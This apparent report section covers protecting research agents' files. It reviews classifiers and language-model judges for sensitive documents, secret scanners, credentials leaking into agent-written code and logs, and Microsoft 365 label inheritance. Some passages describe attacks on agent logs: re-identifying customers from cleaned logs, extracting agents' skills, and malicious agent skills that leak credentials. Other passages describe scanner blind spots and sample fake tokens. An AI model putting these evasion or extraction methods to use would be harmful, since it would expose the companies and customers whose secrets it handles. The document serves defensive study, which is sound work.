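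Then the research agent writes the script containing the rule for which support chats to leave out. The script has no header, follows no template and belongs to a project that didn't exist when employees labeled the old files, so perhaps nothing the classifier learned applies to it. An agent can also remove a marking unintentionally. If it summarizes a restricted memo in its own words for another agent, the summary will contain the sensitive content but probably not the word "Restricted".

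Project names are harder to deal with than headers because they are real evidence of sensitivity. A file that mentions Project Heron is more likely to be sensitive than one that doesn't, just as a cable from Cairo was more likely to be secret. But the name also appears in lunch bookings, and the next project will have a different name.

Markings are still useful. A rule that blocks every outgoing file containing "Restricted" is easy to run, and it catches marked documents that an agent copies whole. The company should run that rule separately from the classifier, so that it can measure how well the classifier does on files without the word.

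A developer could measure how much a classifier relies on leftover markings by deleting headers, template text and project names from the test files and seeing how far the score falls. The developer should also hold back entire projects and the most recent months for testing, instead of a random fifth of the files. Roth found that random splits overstated performance by 2.3 points on average on data that had really changed over time. The gap would presumably be larger for a classifier that had learned project names. The developer should also report the score a classifier gets from document length alone, which takes minutes to compute.

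Zainab and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their system would perform on other organizations' documents. They could at least draw on hundreds of thousands of cables that officials had already labeled. A young company may have three or four finished projects, and if it holds one back for testing, it learns how the classifier handles that project but not much about how it will handle the next one.

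## Language models as judges of sensitive documents

Two files in the hypothetical company's storage contain a string in the format of an access key. One is a tutorial that the research agent downloaded, with a placeholder key, and the other is a script the agent wrote, with a working key. A pattern search flags both. A person can tell them apart because the tutorial has a line like "replace this with your own key", and a large language model often can too.

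Large language models also need fewer labeled examples. Zainab and colleagues trained BERT on thousands of labeled cables, but a large language model has already learned from a great deal of text and can start from a written description of what counts as sensitive. This suits a company with only three or four finished projects to learn from.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to prompt a model with a policy and a document and ask for a verdict in a fixed format, which a program then uses to label or block the file. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for coding agents, which checks each prompt before it reaches the agent's model. On 927 test prompts, the filter scored 96.5% on its main measure and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the harmless ones. A policy in plain sentences worked better than one in a structured data format, and refining it took about 15 minutes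 and ten added lines. The same policy scored between 86.4% and 96.5% on four models, so a company that switches models has to retest even an unchanged policy.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labeled examples. It takes thousands of examples and expensive hardware. Because the model learns the policy during training, a company that changes its policy has to relabel examples and train again. The advantage is that the model learns to classify documents as the examples do, including by distinctions that nobody has managed to put into words.

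### TorchSight

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, compared the two methods. His open-source system, TorchSight, uses a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.5 27B, a model that anyone can download. The 78,358 training samples came from 13 public sources, such as the Enron emails, and from text that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose. They cover seven categories (credentials, personal data, financial, medical, confidential, malicious and safe), divided into 51 subcategories. "Malicious" means attack code and phishing emails, which are dangerous to open but not secret.

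Dobrovolskyi then gave every system the same 1,000 synthetic documents, 250 of them safe, and gave most of the systems another 500 documents from public datasets. All the models received the same instructions.

| System | Accuracy, 1,000 synthetic documents | Safe documents wrongly flagged | Accuracy, 500 outside documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchSight | 95.0% | 2.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, not fine-tuned | 86.3% | n/a | 86.6% |
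| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | n/a |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 48 search patterns | 52.7% | 12.8% | n/a |

The search patterns found 84% of the documents with credentials, which is respectable, and none of the confidential or medical ones.

The systems differ most clearly in their false alarm rates. In a lab with 10,000 files, 100 of them sensitive, TorchSight's rate would produce about 200 false alarms and GPT-5's about 4,800. Even the search patterns raised fewer false alarms than any of the commercial models. But the test included safe documents designed to look dangerous, so the commercial models might do better on ordinary files.

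TorchSight's 50 errors on the main test were mostly harmless. It labeled 22 medical documents as personal data and 10 as confidential. The other 18 errors follow from the published precision and recall figures: it labeled six documents with credentials and five safe documents as malicious, and seven malicious documents as safe. So it labeled none of the 600 documents with credentials or with personal, financial, medical or confidential content as safe. Its recall is therefore 100% for a company that only wants to know which files to lock.

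### Why the comparison flatters TorchSight

No classifier of leaked cables has come close to 100% recall once researchers removed the markings. The best system from Zainab and colleagues missed more than 6% of the sensitive cables. TorchSight's score is probably due more to the test than to the model.

GPT-4 wrote about 59% of the training samples, including 6,134 borderline cases such as safe documents that look dangerous. The 1,000 test documents are also synthetic, and Dobrovolskyi created them himself. He removed exact duplicates, but a test document can still follow the same pattern as a training document even if they share no sentences.

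The perfect score on confidential documents is the least convincing result. Dobrovolskyi lists "TOP SECRET markings" as an example of confidential content. If the test documents carried such markings, the model could have relied on them, as classifiers did with the raw cables. The search patterns failed on this category, but that doesn't rule this out, because the patterns Dobrovolskyi describes match things like card numbers and key formats, not classification markings.

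The 500 outside documents should be a stronger check because people wrote most of them for other purposes. But they include no credentials, financial records or confidential documents. The only safe ones are 80 cybersecurity publications from the US standards agency NIST, which are of little use for predicting false alarms on a company's own scripts and tables. And 400 of the 500 come from the same kinds of collections that supplied the training samples. Dobrovolskyi kept the other 100, a set of medical transcriptions, out of training entirely. The fine-tuned model, TorchSight, did worst on this set, the only source that was new to it. It put 82 of the transcriptions in the right category, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and the original Qwen model got all 100 right. TorchSight filed the other 18 under personal data, so it still treated them as sensitive.

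The answer key has problems as well. Two reviewers relabeled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels. TorchSight had disagreed with the original label on 25 of them, and the reviewers judged the label itself wrong in 15 of those cases. At least 7.5% of the labels in the sample were therefore wrong, which is a higher error rate than TorchSight's own 5% on the main test. With corrected labels, and without five ambiguous documents, TorchSight scored 90.8%. (Ten remaining errors among 195 documents would give about 95%, and Dobrovolskyi doesn't explain the difference.)

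The commercial models were also at a disadvantage. TorchSight had trained on the exact instructions used in the test, while the others saw them for the first time. Each document had one correct category, so a model that filed a medical record under personal data lost a point, even though either label would have locked the file. The untuned Qwen 3.5 27B, a fairly small model, also beat all four commercial models on the synthetic documents, which suggests that the instructions or the scoring suited it better. The commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with stronger ones.

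Dobrovolskyi describes the comparison as a test of how well models follow a shared list of categories out of the box, and he acknowledges that prompts written for each model might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also did not test a better policy. A prompted model may flag a tutorial's example key because its policy does not say that the company considers such keys harmless, and one added sentence could supply that rule. TorchSight learned the rule from thousands of examples. PolicyGuard's ten added lines suggest that the sentence is worth trying first.

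Fine-tuning clearly helped with consistent labels. The untuned Qwen model chose the right subcategory for 19.0% of the documents, and the fine-tuned TorchSight did so for 48.2%. GPT-5 scored 11.6%, partly because it invented subcategories that weren't on the list. Consistent labels matter if an automatic rule has to act on them, since a rule for "api_key" won't apply to a file labeled "aws_access_key_id".

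All the models received only the first 6,000 characters of each document, roughly two pages, which is enough for a memo. In the hypothetical company's agent log, however, the turbine specification appears at the point where run 17 crashed, and TorchSight would miss it unless the company split the log into pieces.

### Secrets that depend on a document's role

An access key is secret wherever it appears, but other information is sensitive because of its role in a decision. Under US freedom-of-information law, an agency may withhold records of its internal deliberations if they are both predecisional, meaning written before the decision, and deliberative, meaning they express opinions or recommendations. A recommendation in a draft memo qualifies, but the same sentence in the announcement of the final policy doesn't.

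In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested whether a small model running on local hardware could find such passages. They used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents and emails. Expert reviewers had marked 1,291 of them (29%) as always deliberative, such as a suggestion that the president announce a new child-care corps. Larooij and Graus tried eight ways of prompting the model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which is about a third the size of the one behind TorchSight. They compared its results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and of earlier classifiers that other researchers had trained on the same sentences.

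They argued that a missed secret is worse than a false alarm, and so focused on recall and F2, a score that combines recall and precision but gives recall more weight:

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

| Method | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labeled sentences | 71.0% | 73.0% | 0.714 |
| Local model, plain question | 45.8% | 70.8% | 0.493 |
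| Local model, reasoning in steps | 74.6% | 54.2% | 0.694 |
| Local model, reasoning in steps plus five hard examples | 80.0% | 54.2% | 0.731 |
| Local model, majority vote | 40.0% | 76.9% | 0.442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain question | 80.8% | 55.4% | 0.740 |
| Flagging every sentence | 100% | 28.7% | 0.668 |

(The last row isn't from the study. It follows from the share of deliberative sentences.)

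When the prompt asked only whether a sentence was deliberative under the exemption, the local model missed more than half of the deliberative sentences. It did much better when the prompt explained the legal test and had the model consider whether the decision was still open, then whether the sentence expressed an opinion, before giving a verdict. Adding five sentences that the model had previously got wrong, with correct reasoning, raised recall to 80%. Gemini did about as well with the simple question alone, and most of the elaborate prompts made its results worse. A small model can nearly match a larger one on this task, but only with a carefully developed prompt.

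The F2 scores make the improvement over BERT look better than it is. The best local method misses about 258 deliberative sentences, compared with 374 for BERT, but it also flags about 873 harmless ones, compared with 339. It raises between four and five extra false alarms for each extra sentence it catches. A program that flagged every sentence would have an F2 score of 0.668, higher than six of the eight local variants, but would save reviewers no work.

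BERT also had an advantage, because sentences from all the documents were mixed before being split into training and test sets. It had therefore probably learned the habits of the people whose writing it was tested on. On the hardest batch of documents, BERT found 57% of the deliberative sentences, while the best local prompt found 75.4% and Gemini found 82.7%, with roughly the same precision. This is the study's best evidence for prompted models, because a company's next project will also differ from the documents it has already labeled.

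Adding a second opinion made the answers slightly less accurate overall. When a second copy of the model gave a different answer from the first and a third copy matched the second, the system switched to the second copy's answer. This changed 1,087 answers from deliberative to not deliberative, and 476 of those changes were wrong. It changed 451 answers in the other direction, and only 129 of those changes were right. In the cable experiments of Zainab and colleagues, however, using a small language model to settle disagreements raised recall. Before a company lets a reviewing model overrule any decision, it should therefore measure whether the model tends to clear files or flag them.

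The sentences that the local model got right under every prompt suggest what it relied on. Of the 268 deliberative ones, 85% contained words like "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the 1,750 others, and 75% contained verbs like "could" or "should", compared with 17%. These signs of someone giving advice are sensible clues for this task, but a training script contains neither kind of word.

The reviewers who labeled the data also judged each sentence in isolation. This made the task manageable, but it left out cases where the correct label depends on the sentence's role in the document. The local model's 80% recall therefore applies only to deliberation that is visible in the wording.

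Most algorithmic insights fall in the part that the test left out. The four lines of code behind run 31 look like the lines behind the 39 less successful runs. Run 31's lines are valuable because of one row in the results table, which is a separate file. A model that reads one file at a time will give all forty rules the same label, however well it reads each file. To tell them apart, it would have to see the script, the results and the old model's training cost together.

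### Sending a secret out to be checked

Most of the strongest language models run on their makers' servers, so a company that uses one to check whether a file may leave its systems has to send the file out first. Larooij and Graus consider this often legally or politically impossible for unreviewed government documents, and Dobrovolskyi points out that even under a contract with the provider, the documents still pass through someone else's systems.

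The risk of sending a file to a model provider for checking depends on the file. Sending a turbine specification could itself violate export controls if the provider's servers are abroad. For a lab that trains language models, the provider may also be a competitor, and the file may explain how to train a model at half the cost. Checking for known patterns locally and sending out only the files that don't match wouldn't protect this file, because it would be among those sent.

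If a company's research agent runs on an outside model, as many do, the model's provider has already received everything the agent read and wrote, including nearly all of the agent log. Asking the same provider to classify the log therefore adds little new exposure, while asking a different one shares the secret with a second company. Files that the agent's programs wrote but the agent never opened, such as most of the console output, would be new even to the original provider.

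Running a model locally avoids the problem, and the hardware is not the main obstacle. A compressed version of TorchSight takes up about 17 gigabytes and processes a document in 4.4 seconds on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. Nine agents might produce 1,224 files in a day, which one such machine would check in about an hour and a half if the files were short. A log of 600,000 characters would count as a hundred documents and take seven minutes. The untuned Qwen model needed about 40 seconds per document, or nearly 14 hours for the same files, so fine-tuning reduces both processing time and errors. Training TorchSight required eight data-center graphics processors.

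Setting up and checking the model takes more work than running it. Larooij and Graus ran their 9B model on a single graphics card, but with the plain question it found only 46% of the deliberative sentences. Fine-tuned models can also be fragile. TorchSight's accuracy fell to nearly zero when it received documents in chat format, because it continued the text instead of classifying it. A company would want to send a few known secrets through its classifier every day to check that it still works. A model fine-tuned on a lab's own secrets may reproduce them, so the lab has to protect the classifier too.

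### Tests on research files

No published test appears to measure how well a language model identifies the sensitive files among research reports, machine-learning code and complete agent logs. TorchSight's scores come from documents like medical notes, phishing emails and tutorials, and the deliberation study used sentences from the 1990s. A few recent experiments on agent logs come closer, but each covers only part of the problem.

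*Soei* (2026) looked for credentials in 45 real sessions with agents and found likely ones in 16 of them. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing customers' details from agent logs hides who the customers are. They generated 240 logs of agents handling records of invented customers and cleaned the logs with common tools. An attacker tried to pick the right customer from a list of 32. After search patterns had removed the email addresses and account numbers they matched, the attacker still identified the customer in 225 of the 240 logs. Some addresses survived in encoded form, for example inside a notification, and the attacker decoded them.

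The attacker did worse on the uncleaned logs, identifying the customer in only 65. Those logs often exposed several customers at once, so the attacker couldn't tell which one the agent had been asked about. The patterns removed the other customers and left the right one. Replacing every customer's details with a consistent pseudonym, in every form the researchers knew about, completely stopped this attack.

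Even then, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer from a row count in 97 of the 240 logs. A row count such as 64 becomes sensitive only when someone combines it with another source, so a model reading the log would have no reason to flag it.

The experiment closest to algorithmic insights is in *RedAct*, by Xu, He and Fung (2026). They gave agents 75 long tasks, such as DNA sequence analysis, together with "skills", which are written instructions containing formulas, thresholds and procedures that help with the task. Then they tested whether someone who had only the agents' logs could recover the skills. On average, agents completed 68.0% of the steps in a task without skills, 76.5% with the original skills, and 73.5% with skills that another model had extracted from the logs. The extracted skills therefore provided about two-thirds of the benefit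 of the originals.

RedAct is a defense against extracting an agent's skills from its logs. A language model reads the skill file and lists the items to protect, a person removes duplicates from the list, and a language model rewrites the log in vaguer terms wherever an item appears. Agents that learned from the rewritten logs did no better than agents without help, although 29.4% of the protected items were still in the text. When the researchers rewrote logs without the list, skills extracted from those logs still gave agents about half the benefit of the originals in tests with Claude Opus 4.6.

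So a language model can hide know-how fairly well when it has a list of what to hide. The hypothetical company has no such list for run 31, because the agent discovered the rule that afternoon and it first appears in the log. The researchers also took the skills in the experiment from public repositories, choosing them because they were useful and specific. RedAct doesn't cover the separate task of deciding which of forty experiments produced something worth protecting.

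A proper test would use complete folders from finished research projects, including logs and failed runs. At least two people who had worked on each project would independently mark the sensitive passages in every file, to measure how often they disagree. The classifier would then be run on whole projects it had never seen, with sensitive files as rare as they are in real projects, so that the false-alarm rate would be realistic. The folders should also include summaries in which one agent restates another's findings.

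A yes-or-no label is too coarse for insights, since a file can mention an idea without giving it away. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) uses a finer scale to measure how much an agent reveals about an invention during a negotiation. A language model compares each message with a list of the invention's secret details and scores each component from 0 to 1. Naming the general approach scores 0.2, revealing about half of the details scores 0.5, and revealing all of them scores 1. Researchers could grade research files in the same way and check whether a classifier catches the files with the highest scores. The classifier must not have access to the list, because the grades are based on it.

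Such a test would be difficult to publish. A lab would probably share only projects whose methods were already public, but a model that learned about a method in training might treat it as common knowledge and fail to flag it. The test would need a model whose training data ended before the method came out. Alternatively, the lab could run the test internally on unpublished work and release only the scores, but outsiders couldn't check them.

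It would also take a lot of work. With 100 sensitive files, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. If 1% of files are sensitive, people have to read about 10,000 files to find those 100, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. Planting known secrets in harmless folders would take much less work, but the researchers would be writing the secrets themselves, as Dobrovolskyi did.

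## Scanning agent-written code and logs for credentials

Credentials are easier to test for than algorithmic insights. Secret scanners, programs that search files for credentials, take little compute. They look for mistakes like the one the hypothetical company's agent made when it pasted a storage key into a script. Researchers have used similar methods on real agent-written code.

### How a secret scanner works

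A scanner first checks the text against rules for known key formats. Each rule is a regular expression, a pattern describing the strings to match, such as GitHub's `ghp_` tokens. The web-traffic scanner in *SecretSifter* (2026) has 134 such rules, for GitHub, Amazon's cloud, OpenAI, Anthropic and other services.

Many credentials have no fixed format. Only 55.4% of the secrets in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of a company that sells secret detection, matched a rule for a specific service. To find the rest, a scanner can measure entropy, which is how unpredictable a string's characters are:

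H = −Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string that is character c, and the sum runs over each distinct character. A string that repeats one character scores 0, and a string of 36 different characters scores about 5.2. The default cutoff in *SecretSifter* is 3.5. Since a string of n characters can't score above log2 n, that cutoff ignores everything shorter than 12 characters, including many passwords that people make up, such as `Summer2026!`, which scores 3.1.

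The words around a string also help identify credentials. A random-looking string is much more likely to be a credential if it is named `apiKey` or `clientSecret`, according to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials in live websites. Checking entropy alone raises many false alarms on websites because they contain many random-looking filenames.

Some scanners then send the key to the service it seems to belong to and see whether the service accepts it. Acceptance shows that the key works, but many keys can't be tested this way. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million secrets in its customers' open incidents that no automatic test can check, and rates 17,000 of them as critical and another 80,000 as high risk. The company sells detectors for these secrets, so it has a commercial interest in warning about them, but its reasoning is sound because a password for an internal database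 may work even though no outside scanner can try it.

The last step is to block the key before it spreads. Developers share code by pushing (uploading) it to a common repository, and a scanner can refuse a push that contains a key. GitHub's push protection does this for common key formats. Once a key has been pushed, deleting it from the next version doesn't remove it from the repository's history, so the owner has to revoke it. Many owners don't. When GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

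### A token, a placeholder and a file hash

Suppose an agent's script contains these three invented strings:

```
token     = "ghp_R7kaFwD9tp3MxZ2kQhR5VnJ7wcDY8p3sLZeB"
token     = "ghp_xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx"
shard_md5 = "7a3e0b57c91f3a07e2bd5c798fa610e3"
```

The first string looks like a working GitHub token, the second is a placeholder from a tutorial, and the third is a hash computed from a data file to show whether the file has changed.

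| Check | Token | Placeholder | File hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known format | Match | Match | No match |
| Entropy (without the prefix) | 4.7 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Nearby word | "token" | "token" | "md5" |
| Live test | GitHub accepts it | Unnecessary | No service to ask |
| Outcome | Block the push | Ignore | Ignore |

The format rule alone would flag the first two strings, and entropy alone would flag the first and third. An entropy cutoff above 4 would exclude hashes, which use only 16 different characters, but it would also exclude some real keys that use the same 16. *SecretSifter* instead ignores strings made up of only these characters unless nearby words suggest cryptography, so it would miss a real key named `shard_md5`.

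Secret scanners can mistake readable placeholders for real credentials. For example, `ghp_ThisIsNotARealTokenJustAnExampleOnly` matches the format of a GitHub personal access token, and the part after the prefix has an entropy of 4.4 bits per character. *Argus* (2025) reports that tools relying on format and entropy often fail to dismiss such strings, whereas language models can recognize them as fake.

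Scanners also miss real keys because of small flaws in their rules. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surrounding text. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, caught an Amazon key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed one in `f(AKIA...)`, because its rule accepted only certain characters after the key, and a closing parenthesis wasn't one of them. The rule also rejected commas and ampersands, so Gitleaks missed keys in the middle of web addresses. The fault affected six of the nine credential types that Gitleaks detected in version 8.21.2. Mishra's own scanner missed keys for the email service SendGrid that ended in a hyphen, as about one in 64 do.

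Both projects had passed their own tests, which always put the sample keys in the usual position. Agents put keys in commands, function calls and web addresses, so a company that relies on a scanner should plant fake keys in all of these places and count how many the scanner catches.

False alarms are a much smaller problem than they were for the document classifiers. In three open-source Python projects, Gitleaks raised 12 alerts, TruffleHog, another popular scanner, raised 27 with its live test switched off, and Mishra's scanner raised ten. A person can read that many alerts in a few minutes. All ten alerts from Mishra's scanner were false, and most came from a documentation template for database addresses.

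### Credentials in AI-assisted code

The most widely cited figures come from GitGuardian, which found in 2025 that 3.2% of the public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. From April, its commits were also about twice as long on average, which gave each one more chances for a mistake.

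The yearly average of 3.2% is inconsistent with the monthly rates, the highest of which was 3.1%. The average should also have been pulled down by the growth in Claude Code's commits, from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, when its rate was low. The company may have calculated the yearly and monthly figures differently. It also identifies Claude Code's commits by a tag in the commit message, so if a developer deletes the tag, the AI-written code is counted in the comparison group.

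*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats GitGuardian's counts as a vendor's measurement rather than a census, because they depend on the company's detectors and its definition of a secret. GitGuardian's revisions support this. It originally reported 23.8 million new secrets for 2024. Its latest report gives 28.65 million for 2025 and a 34% increase over 2024, which implies only about 21.4 million for 2024. The 2024 figure fell because GitGuardian reran the older data through a better filter for false alarms.

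*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), the best academic measurement, however, found apparent credentials less often in agents' code than in human code. It examined the code added in 8,933 pull requests (proposed changes) to public repositories with more than 100 stars. Text resembling a hardcoded credential (one written directly into the code) appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones.

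| Source | AI-assisted code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, commits in 2025 | 3.2% (Claude Code) | 1.5% (all public commits) |
| Kraishan, pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | 0.9% (five agents) | 2.2% (people) |
| Kraishan, same period | 3.3% (Claude Code) | 2.2% (people) |

Claude Code had the highest rate of pull requests flagged for credentials among the five agents in Kraishan's data, but its 3.3% rate represents only about eight of 241 analyzed pull requests. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 6.5%. Its median pull request also changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Kraishan searched for patterns without testing whether the keys worked, so placeholders and test passwords count as credentials.

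The choice of repositories may explain much of the disagreement about agents in general. Popular projects have maintainers who review changes, and often scanners too, while GitGuardian's data also includes hobby projects. A lab's internal code may be more likely to contain secrets than either. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the difference to developers taking less care with code they think outsiders can't see.

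*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI-generated code. A security checker found 5,199 hardcoded credentials in one model's Java code and 784 in the human code. The model presumably had no real keys to expose, so this shows a tendency to hardcode credentials rather than actual leaks. Whether an agent leaks real credentials depends on which ones it can access.

All of these measurements cover older agents, so they don't establish how often today's agents expose credentials. As a rough estimate, if nine agents write 108 scripts a day and 1.3% to 3.2% of them contain a credential, the company should expect one to four exposed credentials a day. A scanner would probably catch most of them.

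### How secrets get into agent logs

A well-written script reads its key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A scanner that checks the script will correctly find no key. But if the script fails and the agent prints all the environment variables to find out why, the key goes into the agent log. A key stored in a configuration file also ends up in the log if the agent opens the file to check one setting, because the log stores the whole file.

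When a program run by an agent prints a key, the agent software feeds the output back to the model and records it. Printing a key used to be fairly harmless, since the output usually went to the developer's own screen. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which here are downloadable packages of instructions and scripts for agents. It found credential leaks in 520 skills, of which 83 were malicious and the rest careless. The careless skills had 1,371 problems, and 1,007 of these were programs that printed credentials, mostly for debugging.

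Checking only the agent's final report would miss most leaked secrets. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models, all now superseded, on 100 scenarios each. Secrets appeared in the logs in more than 60% of the scenarios but almost never in the answer to the user.

Logs also tend to reach more people than the files they copy. Perhaps two engineers can open a configuration file, while the log that quotes it goes to the company that runs the model, to whoever debugs the agent, and perhaps to a shared forum. Some developers publish their logs. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data from session records in public repositories, including material that the developers couldn't read.

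Credentials are hard to remove from agent logs once the logs are public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest public collection, contains almost 18,000 sessions that developers had chosen to record and push to public repositories, including the output of each command. Before releasing the data, the researchers removed names and email addresses with one program and credentials with TruffleHog. Their ethics statement describes this cleaning for the users' prompts and the agents' responses but doesn't mention command output, where a printed key would appear. In Mishra's tests, TruffleHog missed four of ten credential types when each key stood alone, and it recognized an Amazon key only when the matching secret key was nearby. Cleaning the dataset also left the original sessions unchanged in the developers' public repositories.

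Agents leave credentials in less obvious records too. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can choose "allow always", and the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a hidden settings file in the project folder. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and found this file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files (33) contained credentials, including tokens for publishing packages on npm. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) covered the study in April.

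Unlike an outside scanner, a company knows its own keys, so it can search a log for each key's exact value. Data-loss prevention products also offer this method. The programmer Simon Willison wrote a small tool to check his own agent logs this way before publishing them. The tool also searches for common encodings of each key, since software often adds backslashes when it saves text in a log (Willison, 2026, *scan-for-secrets 0.1*). Searching for exact values finds even a password with no recognizable format and low entropy, but not a customer's password that the company has never seen.

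It is better to keep credentials out of the log in the first place. Redacting everything that looks suspicious can severely impair the agent. Xia and Park (2026) report in *SlotGuard* that agents' success rate fell to 2.5% under a generic redaction tool, because the agents need details such as file paths. Their tool replaces each secret with a fake one in the same format and restores the real value only on the local machine. None of the 852 credentials they planted leaked, and agents completed almost as many tasks as with unmodified logs.

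### The release of Claude Code's source code

On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code. Version 2.1.88 of its npm package included a source map, a file that links the compressed program to the original readable code. The map led to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the release, blamed human error in packaging, and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. The company withdrew the version, but people had copied the code to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

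A secret scanner would have had nothing to find if Anthropic is right that the files held no credentials, but a check of the package's contents would have caught the mistake. The developer's settings determine which files from the project folder npm puts in a package. A software engineer pointed out in SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* that one error in those settings can expose everything. Just before publishing, a program can compare the files in the finished package with an approved list and stop the release if any are not on it. A source map wouldn't be on that list, and neither would the settings file that Lakera found. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the release had not bypassed its normal safeguards, which suggests that they included no such check or that it didn't cover source maps.

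An approved list works without judging what a file says. That suits software releases, where the company knows in advance which files belong in the package. It is less useful for the hypothetical agent's report, which belongs on the shared forum but contains the sentence that reveals run 31.

### Secrets without a format

A secret scanner's other checks do no better than its format rules on the four lines behind run 31, because the lines contain no random-looking strings and no server could confirm that the rule has any value.

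Adding a language model to the scanner doesn't necessarily help it find more secrets. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses search patterns to pick out candidate strings and a model to classify which of them are real secrets. This reduces false alarms, but the model checks only the strings that the patterns select, so the four lines would never reach it.

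Researchers who collect agent logs have run into the same limit. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays people's chats with coding agents, uses a website that removes keys, passwords, user names and email addresses from a chat before uploading it. The website still warns participants that a chat may contain code they aren't allowed to share. Participants may remember what was in their chats, whereas nobody at the hypothetical company has read the agent log.

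## How Microsoft 365 labels what its AI writes

Scanners and classifiers assess a file by its contents, but software can also use the file's sources. If an agent wrote a report from a restricted memo, the report is probably restricted too, even if it repeats none of the memo's phrases. Label inheritance is the rule that a new file takes its label from its sources. Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, applies this rule when its AI assistant, Copilot, writes a document.

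Label inheritance requires no understanding of the text, so in principle it could protect even the four lines behind run 31. But it works only if the sources have correct labels and the new file is of a type that can hold one. Research files often meet neither condition.

### Labels in Microsoft Purview

Microsoft Purview manages labels and data-loss prevention in Microsoft 365. An administrator lists the labels from least to most restrictive, such as Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential. A label's position in the list is its priority, and each file can have only one label. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* advises keeping the list short, because labels became noticeably less effective in practice when users had more than five main labels.

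The label is readable text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data that accompanies the contents. It stays with the file when someone moves it, and other companies' software can read it. Some labels also add a header, footer or watermark, or encrypt the file so that only certain people can open it. Encryption comes with usage rights, which determine what those people may do. The most important one for AI is EXTRACT, the right to copy text. Copilot summarizes an encrypted file only if the user it is acting for has both VIEW and EXTRACT. A user with only VIEW gets a link to the file.

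A file can get its label in four ways. The simplest is for its author to pick one from a menu. If the author later lowers or removes the label, Office by default prompts for a reason, but only once per session.

A file can also get a default label from its library, a shared folder in Microsoft's file-storage service SharePoint. In September 2025 Microsoft released a default that covers every unprotected Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF file in a library, according to its *Doc library default labeling for SharePoint Online and Copilot* (2025).

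Automatic rules assign labels by looking for patterns, such as credit card numbers, or by running a trained classifier. In Office apps, a rule runs while a person edits the document, and that person can reject the label. In SharePoint, rules run on stored files with nobody present, so an agent's files need the SharePoint rules. The fourth way a file can get a label is by inheriting it.

### What automatic rules can and can't prove

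Microsoft has limited SharePoint's automatic rules to 100,000 newly labeled files a day per organization. Microsoft's *Auto-labeling scale increase for SharePoint and OneDrive* (2026) announces an increase to 500,000, with general release from October. At 136 files per agent per day, the old limit would cover about 735 agents like the hypothetical company's and the new one about 3,700, so volume is not the obstacle for a company with nine agents.

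Microsoft's instructions for automatic labeling give no recall, precision or accuracy figures. An administrator has to run each new rule in simulation mode, which can take 12 hours and produces a list of the files that the rule would label. The administrator can estimate precision by checking a sample of those files, but can't work out recall from the list because it leaves out the sensitive files that the rule missed.

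### Copilot takes the highest label

When Copilot writes a document from several labeled files, the document gets the highest-priority label among them. In an example from Microsoft, Copilot drafts a proposal from a financial analysis labeled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labeled Confidential, and the proposal becomes Highly Confidential. If L stands for a label's position in the list, the rule is:

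L(new document) = max(L(source 1), L(source 2), …)

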